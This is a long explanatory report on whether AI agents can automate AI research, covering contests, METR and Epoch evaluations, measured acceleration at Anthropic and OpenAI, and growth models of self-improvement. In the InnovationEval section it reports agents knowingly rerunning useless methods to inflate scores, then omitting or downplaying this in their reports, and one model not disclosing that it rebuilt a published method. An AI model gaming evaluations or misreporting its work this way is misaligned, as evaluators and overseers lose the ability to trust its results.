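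Almost all the models found the same successful ideas, so they differed mainly in how they ran their experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried rejected ideas after the recipe changed, since a setting that did nothing before might now help. When single changes stopped working, Fable 5 looked for pairs of changes that hurt results separately but improved them together.

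The instructions also slightly overstated how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and these runs cluster near the top of the ranking. In 42 of these, it also found that the same recipe with the same seed gives slightly different results each time, because the chips are not perfectly deterministic. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes on one seed and find differences that would otherwise take many more runs to detect. Fan and colleagues saw similar experimental care in the one model that edited its own weights without breaking itself.

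No run produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the contest discourages new ideas or the models have reached a limit.

### Why a benchmark in May gave 9%

Three months earlier, the AI company Intology had published a much weaker result. In its NanoGPT-Bench, agents recovered 9.3% of the progress humans had made on the speedrun over five months. Prime Intellect notes that the agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips, also without internet access.

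Extra time does not explain the difference, because Fable 5 had already closed 41% of its gap after one day. Newer models explain more of it, since GPT-5.5, which was available in May, closed only 8% in the August contest. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because the benchmarks measure different stretches of human progress and GPT-5.5's August run was short.

Access to other people's solutions may matter as much as the model. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment that spring in which agents could read the public entries. GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930, both beating the human record at the time of 2,990. GPT-5.5's result was 284 steps better than its result in August, when it had no access. But people also stepped in about 100 times in the spring experiment, and the two agents together used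 around 14,000 chip-hours, while GPT-5.5's August run could have used little more than 200.

One stage of the spring experiment isolates the effect better, because Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check. Neither agent could improve on the baseline in that stage. The agents set their later records by combining and tuning methods that human contestants had posted, some of which appeared while the agents were running.

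Even without internet access, the August agents may have known some of the published methods from training. The 2,600-step target is also partly the work of AI if later contestants built on the record that Opus 4.7 set in May.

Applying a method from one problem to another falls between combining a contest's known tricks and inventing a new one, and a good deal of useful human research consists of it. *CIFAR* is a standard set of small images, and people compete to train a classifier on it quickly. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable sped up this training by starting with shrunken images and enlarging them as training went on. Contestants working on ImageNet, a larger image collection, had used the trick for years, but nobody had entered it in the public CIFAR contest. Four of Fable's five runs included some form of it.

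### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress over a wider range of work with its "time horizon". Its researchers time people on a large set of tasks, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with longer and more open-ended tasks.

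*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length, called the time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year, to about ten working weeks. The doubling time is more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size amounts to about four months of progress. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a bias that has not been tested.

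The update also included tasks with no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure to design useful evaluations bears directly on self-improvement, because once successors exhaust the existing tests, someone has to write better ones.

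### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models can invent new techniques, using a benchmark called InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results from October. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. They had to devise a new technique for post-training, the stage after pretraining, that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

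Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training and gained partly from a trick that Epoch ruled out. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The trick was to repeat nearly identical training runs and report the best result. If an agent runs a method that does nothing ten times, the best result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical one, which can be mistaken for a real improvement. Both agents' working notes show that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only briefly, and Sol's omitted them.

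In the speedrun, the same model, Fable 5, came first, and Prime Intellect found no cheating in hundreds of hourly checks. Prime Intellect had seen agents exploit the statistical test in earlier runs and had rewritten its rules so that agents would gain nothing by trying for lucky results. The model's conduct differed between the two tests at least partly because the evaluators differed. InnovationEval also needed people to check each result by hand, which removes some of the benefit of automating the research.

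While Epoch was finishing the study, companies released newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it didn't disclose in its report. Fable 5.1 began to build it but gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. Even with the right idea, none of the three matched the original, so the models must also have fallen short in carrying it out.

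SDPO is a hard standard because it is one published success, chosen after the fact, and most human attempts at a new training technique presumably fail. A fairer estimate of the gap would come from comparing the agents with several human teams that each had 3,000 chip-hours and no guarantee that a better method existed.

### Answering an open research question

Researchers often have to decide what evidence would settle a question, and no program can score that decision. Some developers have therefore sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. One of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But developers can submit many papers and publicise only the successes, and conference reviewing is inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results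 imply that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-informed judges. They gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, then asked the original authors to grade the results. They call these tests shadow evaluations. One question was whether engineers can break a language model's personality into traits and adjust them through its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that sounds when a certain kind of model, which makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate in use.

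Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and had six days, $3,000 for model use, graphics chips for experiments and full web access. The authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. This surprised the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. Of those 11 collaborators, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the authors' own early ideas.

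The agents then gave up on those ideas too soon. The agent studying personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The one building the alarm tried six approaches on small or artificial data, rejected them all within 14 hours, and never changed course in the 110 hours that remained before its original deadline. It concluded that no signal inside the model could give a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

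Criticism from an automatic reviewer did not help the two agents. The reviewer never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the flaws that human experts later raised, but it listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if models can judge research better than they can do it, developers could use the models' verdicts as a training signal, much as Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers. However, the experiment cannot show that the models judged the papers well, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally reliable.

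### Was the scaffold to blame?

Budgeting time, deciding when to stop exploring and remembering instructions all depend partly on the scaffold. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), objected that the study had tested the combination of Opus 4.8 and OpenClaw, and that a better scaffold might have changed the result with the same model. OpenClaw also had a bug that forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its memory of the work at each restart.

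Kirgis and colleagues had tried to answer this by repeating the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. Sol made one real improvement, finding a data set in which conditions had changed naturally. Otherwise it failed in much the same way, with weak experiments and no new contribution. It misjudged its budget in the opposite direction, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) reports similar problems, including impatience and poor resource management, in agents that used a different scaffold and older models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.

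The scaffold is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure, but one rerun cannot rule out a much better scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues had Fable 5 revise their scaffold after the pilot runs, and it made sweeping changes based on a single example. Searching for a better scaffold automatically with a loop like AIDE², which tried 99 rewrites in its main run, would cost about $300,000 for model use alone, at $3,000 a trial. Experts would also have to spend days reading each paper.

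The small sample is a more serious weakness. The study covers two papers and five runs, including two pilots. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was that an agent had a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. An agent with that chance would fail twice in a row about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The low grades are stronger evidence than the number of failures, because neither paper came close to acceptance. Still, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this.

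Public tests may also understate the abilities of the systems that AI companies have internally. Kirgis and colleagues state that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Anthropic's staff may have access to a more capable version than the one that failed in InnovationEval.

GPT-5.6 Sol was given all three kinds of test, and its results were weaker on those that left more decisions to it, although the tests use different scales.

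### Measurable failures and promising proposals

Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, shows the same divide within one field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report that agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Comparing best results favours whoever can make and score the most attempts, but a company choosing a method would also use the best one.

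The same month, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, which tests whether models can tell which research is worth doing. Each model read 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and picked the better of each pair. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the best model was probably a little better than guessing and almost certainly worse than the experts.

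Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. Differences this small could be luck, but they show no sign of the rapid improvement that METR found on tasks with a definite answer.

### Why mathematics went differently

AI systems overtook the best mathematicians during the same few months. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

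Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That success rate would be poor for a laboratory that had to pay for a large training run for each attempt, but a failed attempt in mathematics uses only the computation needed to produce it. A computer can also identify the successes when the output is a formal proof. The Xena Project found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with formal proof code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error.

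These results make it hard to attribute the failures in machine-learning research to a general lack of creativity. A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis can presumably think of an unusual experiment, but in machine learning it lacks prompt and reliable feedback. Lean rejects an invalid proof step at once. A machine-learning experiment can fail because the idea is wrong, but also because the code has a bug, the dataset is too small, or the random seed was unlucky. The agents in the shadow evaluations went wrong here by treating a few weak tests as a refutation of the idea.

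In mathematics, people also chose the problem. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work. A proof of a famous conjecture is therefore little evidence of whether an AI can choose a research direction.

### Whether judgement is a lasting requirement

Developers improve models fastest on tasks whose results can be scored for reinforcement learning, but the merit of a research direction may take months to become clear. As long as that remains true, models' research judgement is likely to lag behind their mathematics and programming. The results of *TASTE* and METR's test of evaluation design both fit this expectation.

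Judgement covers several skills, and some of them are already improving. Experienced researchers spend much of their effort deciding when to repeat a test, distrust a negative result or revisit an old idea. In the speedrun, these habits help lower the step count. In the spring, Prime Intellect complained that its agents abandoned promising methods early and rarely removed useless parts of a recipe. By August, the best models were good at both persisting with promising methods and removing what didn't help. Developers can build more contests like this one, although nobody knows how far habits learned on a 124-million-parameter model carry over to research questions with no comparable measure of success. In the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8 wrote better papers when it reasoned at greater length, so more computation may help somewhat even without new training.

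It is also unclear how much judgement a successor requires. Kirgis and colleagues leave open what share of the work on the most advanced models is open-ended research and what share is steady improvement on known measures. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up narrow, measurable work such as making models more efficient, but doubt that this will lead to broad self-improvement. In the meantime, people can supply the judgement that AI systems lack. They still do so at Anthropic, where METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

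Whether AI agents could keep improving their successors without people depends on which kind of judgement they lack. Suppose one research idea in 50 works. An agent that picks ideas at random needs 50 experiments on average to find a good one, while an agent whose picks are three times as likely to work needs about 17. Picking poorly therefore triples the number of experiments without stopping progress, and a company with enough computing power could run the extra ones if they were small, though perhaps not if they were full training runs. More experiments don't help an agent that cannot tell a real improvement from a lucky result. It will find more false successes the more it tries, as Sol and Fable 5 did when they reran the same useless method, and it may build its successor on them.

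## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

Inside AI companies, people and models together build the most capable models in the world, with people supplying the research judgement that models lack. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much AI contributes to this work. Some figures cover inputs to the research, such as code, working time and spending on AI, while others cover how quickly the resulting models improve. At Anthropic, code per engineer has grown eightfold, but the best outside estimate is that the models improve about twice as fast as they used to.

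### Counting code and asking staff

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

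Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude delivered over 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to write them. Claude saved Anthropic less work than that if the company would never have assigned someone to the job for four years.

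In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all its AI tools but its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research thought this equivalence very unlikely.

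Staff surveys have other weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also runs experiments that compare developers' work with and without AI. In an update on that work, METR (2026) concluded that it had probably underestimated how much AI helps, because the experiment was missing many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most.

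OpenAI's account of its own research acceleration includes a graph of its researchers' spending on tokens. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, gives a reading of the graph in which a researcher at the 90th percentile was spending $7,500 a day by 15 August, twice as much as on 10 July. At that rate, spending would grow about a thousandfold in a year, so it cannot continue for long, even if the real cost is only a tenth of the list price, as dprkay guesses. The graph does not measure what researchers gain from using AI this heavily.

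### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before, which limits the overall speedup. In computing, this is called Amdahl's law. Suppose writing code takes half the time needed to develop a model, and waiting for training runs takes the other half. If coding becomes eight times as fast, development takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, development would be only twice as fast.

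At Anthropic, Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has already become a bottleneck. Staff also have far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue.

By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting even larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

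A gain of that size for researchers could still be compatible with a mere doubling in the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, breaks the calculation into three steps:

1. Better models come from more training compute as well as better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
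2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work about four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary speed-up may have reached about ten.

Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower, so the result's similarity to the Slack polls only weakly supports either number. The calculation still shows that a company could get much more work out of each researcher without its models improving at nearly the same rate.

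### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR sent staff to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure output directly. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It relied on Anthropic's scores for unreleased models instead of testing those models itself.

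METR tracked progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A single benchmark is useful for comparing models only for a while, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. The index estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. Suppose an older model solves most of an easy test and half of a medium one, while a newer model solves most of the medium test and half of a hard one. Because both models took the medium test, the index can compare them even if the older one never took the hard test.

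METR compared the rate at which scores rose after October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Using models from all developers | 1.4 |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace. But Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and how to construct the scale.

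The choice of scale matters because the index has no natural unit. "Twice as fast" makes sense only if ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten points near the bottom. Whether they do depends on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and METR found that changing this assumption moved the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone is compatible with almost no acceleration.

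METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The pace of improvement may have increased, or Anthropic may have made a single leap with its larger Mythos models and then continued at its earlier pace. According to Mowshowitz, a single leap could explain the scores of public models alone, but not those of newer internal models. There may have been both a leap and a faster pace afterwards. When dprkay refitted METR's graph to allow a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope after it, the new slope was 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one.

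Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They based this judgement partly on evidence the public cannot see, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions affected them, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

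### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, removing AI's share of the increase would leave it at about 1.2 times the old pace. AI would then be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2).

That is close to Anthropic's own estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Brinsa adds that the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in that version.

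The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic told investors in November that it might be about to meet that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold. The uncertainty in all these estimates is larger than the gap between them and the threshold.

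The 80% figure is harder to assess than the pace itself, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and AI became the main cause later. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that colleagues now test many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and a third favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

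A blogger proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, asking whether Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on the public ECI in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents of the time were not good enough.

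This explanation fits the public data well. It would also help explain the figure of 1.4 for all developers, because the earlier period already contains OpenAI's faster progress. Epoch AI confirms that capabilities accelerated in 2024, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not trained them for. An index can therefore accelerate partly because companies have begun training models for the kind of task it contains. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index has more agentic and coding tasks than Epoch's, which would make it more sensitive to such training.

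METR could test this idea better than outsiders could because it had seen Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, and it still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Its attribution is therefore worth taking seriously, but outsiders cannot check it.

### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining, an earlier stage of development. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so if OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first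 period and about 14% a year in the second.

Standard scaling laws predict the opposite of this change. Each further drop of the same size should take a larger multiple of computing power than the last, so progress should gradually slow. METR's estimates of the ratio range from four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

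In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw objects that OpenAI may simply have been catching up. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The model that broke the trend, code-named Spud, appeared around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its problems fixed, the company could apply its backlog of ideas and use computing power that had been out of reach. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be long enough for another large training run. Human researchers could have done all this without much help from AI. Gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

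A two-year stall would inflate the ratio by making the earlier trend unusually flat. If the fitted lines are right, loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.05 a year over the whole period, and the recent rate is three to four times that average instead of seven. Progress in 2026 was still unusually fast, as one would expect if a company released two years of delayed improvements in one year.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. That supports gw's account of OpenAI, but catching up at OpenAI cannot explain an acceleration at Anthropic,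 if there was one. The two companies measured loss on different data, so their figures are not directly comparable.

### Why loss and capability scores disagree

If models suddenly became much better at predicting text, their scores on other tests should presumably have accelerated too. But neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026. METR did find an acceleration at a different company, Anthropic, but it began earlier, in late 2025.

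Part of the explanation is that pretraining loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan also observes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capabilities while hardly changing loss.

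In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest how the two measures could diverge. Performance on most benchmarks depends both on how well a model predicts the next token, which loss measures, and on how well it uses a long series of tokens, for example to plan, try an approach and correct mistakes. A company can improve either ability, and OpenAI's balance between the two has changed over time. In 2024 and 2025, its models may have gained mostly from better use of long reasoning, so scores rose while loss stayed nearly flat. If gains from pretraining then sped up while gains from reasoning slowed, the trend in scores could have stayed much the same.

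METR presents this as a possible explanation, and its notes receive less review than its full reports. If it is right, the sevenfold figure covers one part of model development and is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI's models are improving overall. The fall in loss also would not independently confirm that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

### What people contribute to the team

The measured acceleration comes from teams where people still choose the goals. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to decide what to pursue.

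In one internal study, Anthropic's researchers identified 129 moments in real work sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with the person's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. So a model can often help a researcher who has gone wrong, but would usually have made things worse for one who was already on a good path. This suggests that people and models together can do better than either alone, provided that someone can tell when to take the model's advice.

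The results of a team of people and AI do not show how AI would do without the people. Suppose the people choose the research directions, and this takes a twentieth of the working time. If AI did everything else instantly, the team would work 20 times as fast. Removing the people might speed up the work further, or the agents might use most of their computing power on experiments not worth running. To find out, a company would have to let AI build several successors without people and compare them with those a mixed team built from the same starting point. METR's interviews found early signs of more autonomous work in parts of model training, but no company has published such a comparison.

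Anthropic argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never acquired good research judgement, because most progress comes from scaling things up, finding what breaks and fixing it. That is a good reason to expect teams of people and AI to keep benefiting from better models. But as long as people do a fixed share of the work at a fixed speed, they limit how fast the team can go, so it could keep producing better models indefinitely without continuing to speed up.

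The gain compounds only if each new model makes the next one arrive sooner or improve by more. A single speedup does not show this, because a better tool can move a company from one steady rate to a higher one. Dprkay suspects that Anthropic's progress ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached double, which would be an early sign of compounding. METR's public data cannot distinguish this from a constant rate, because the confidence interval for the whole year runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

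Computing power also kept growing while these companies collected their data. Many algorithms work better in larger training runs, so measured gains may be larger than the same ideas would have produced with a fixed supply of chips. Tom Davidson, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), expects this effect to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, but he had to guess how they measure it.

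## Growth models: how much automation keeps progress going

Economists use growth models to study whether faster research keeps producing still faster research, which a year of measurements at Anthropic cannot show. They first built these models to explain how economies keep growing even though new ideas get harder to find. The models give a condition under which AI progress would speed up even if nobody added chips or researchers, and describe what happens when that condition fails.

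### The condition for acceleration

Let S stand for the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Let R stand for research input, the combined effort of people and AI systems. The usual assumption is

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how strongly extra research raises the pace. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is smaller, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the pace that a given research effort can achieve.

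*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through the case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1.

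If r is 1.2, for example, doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The chips can then run 2.3 times as many researchers, which is more than the next doubling requires.

If people still do part of the work, doubling S no longer doubles R. Suppose R rises only as S^a, with a between 0 and 1. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(aλ − β), so progress accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1. With r = 1.2, a must exceed 1/1.2, or about 0.83, so each doubling of S must raise research input by at least 78%. If r is 1 or less, progress doesn't accelerate even with full automation.

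### Below the threshold, progress slows without stopping

Progress does not plateau below this threshold. The table assumes λ = 1 and β = 0.83, so r = 1.2, and that the first doubling of S takes a year.

| Value of a | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for 10 doublings (1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI does all the research) | 11% shorter | 6.3 years | 8.3 years |
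| 0.83 | The same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.5 | 26% longer | 35 years | 390 years |
| 0 (AI does not help) | 78% longer | 410 years | 133,000 years |

In the bottom two rows, S still eventually passes every level, though the gains come more and more slowly. In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine years, so the formula must stop being accurate before then.

The formula assumes that β never changes and that another doubling is always possible, so it rules out a plateau. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot of fixed height clears the lower branches and then can't reach any more apples. Progress continues only if the harvest leads to a taller robot, which for AI means a more capable model.

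The table also holds chips and staff fixed, but real companies keep adding both. If those inputs grow steadily and a × r is below 1, S eventually grows exponentially at 1 / (1 − a × r) times the rate it would without AI's help. Progress is then twice as fast when a × r is 0.5 and ten times as fast when it is 0.9. The doubled pace that METR estimates at Anthropic is therefore compatible with feedback far below the threshold.

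### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use estimates that both triple each year, which gives r = 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines 2.5-fold annual growth in efficiency with 2.4-fold growth in staff and gets r = 1.07.

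Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives a range of 1 to 4. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave later figures, also for Forethought, as did Ho and Whitfill in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025). Ege Erdil and colleagues had studied computer chess in 2024.

| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
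|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
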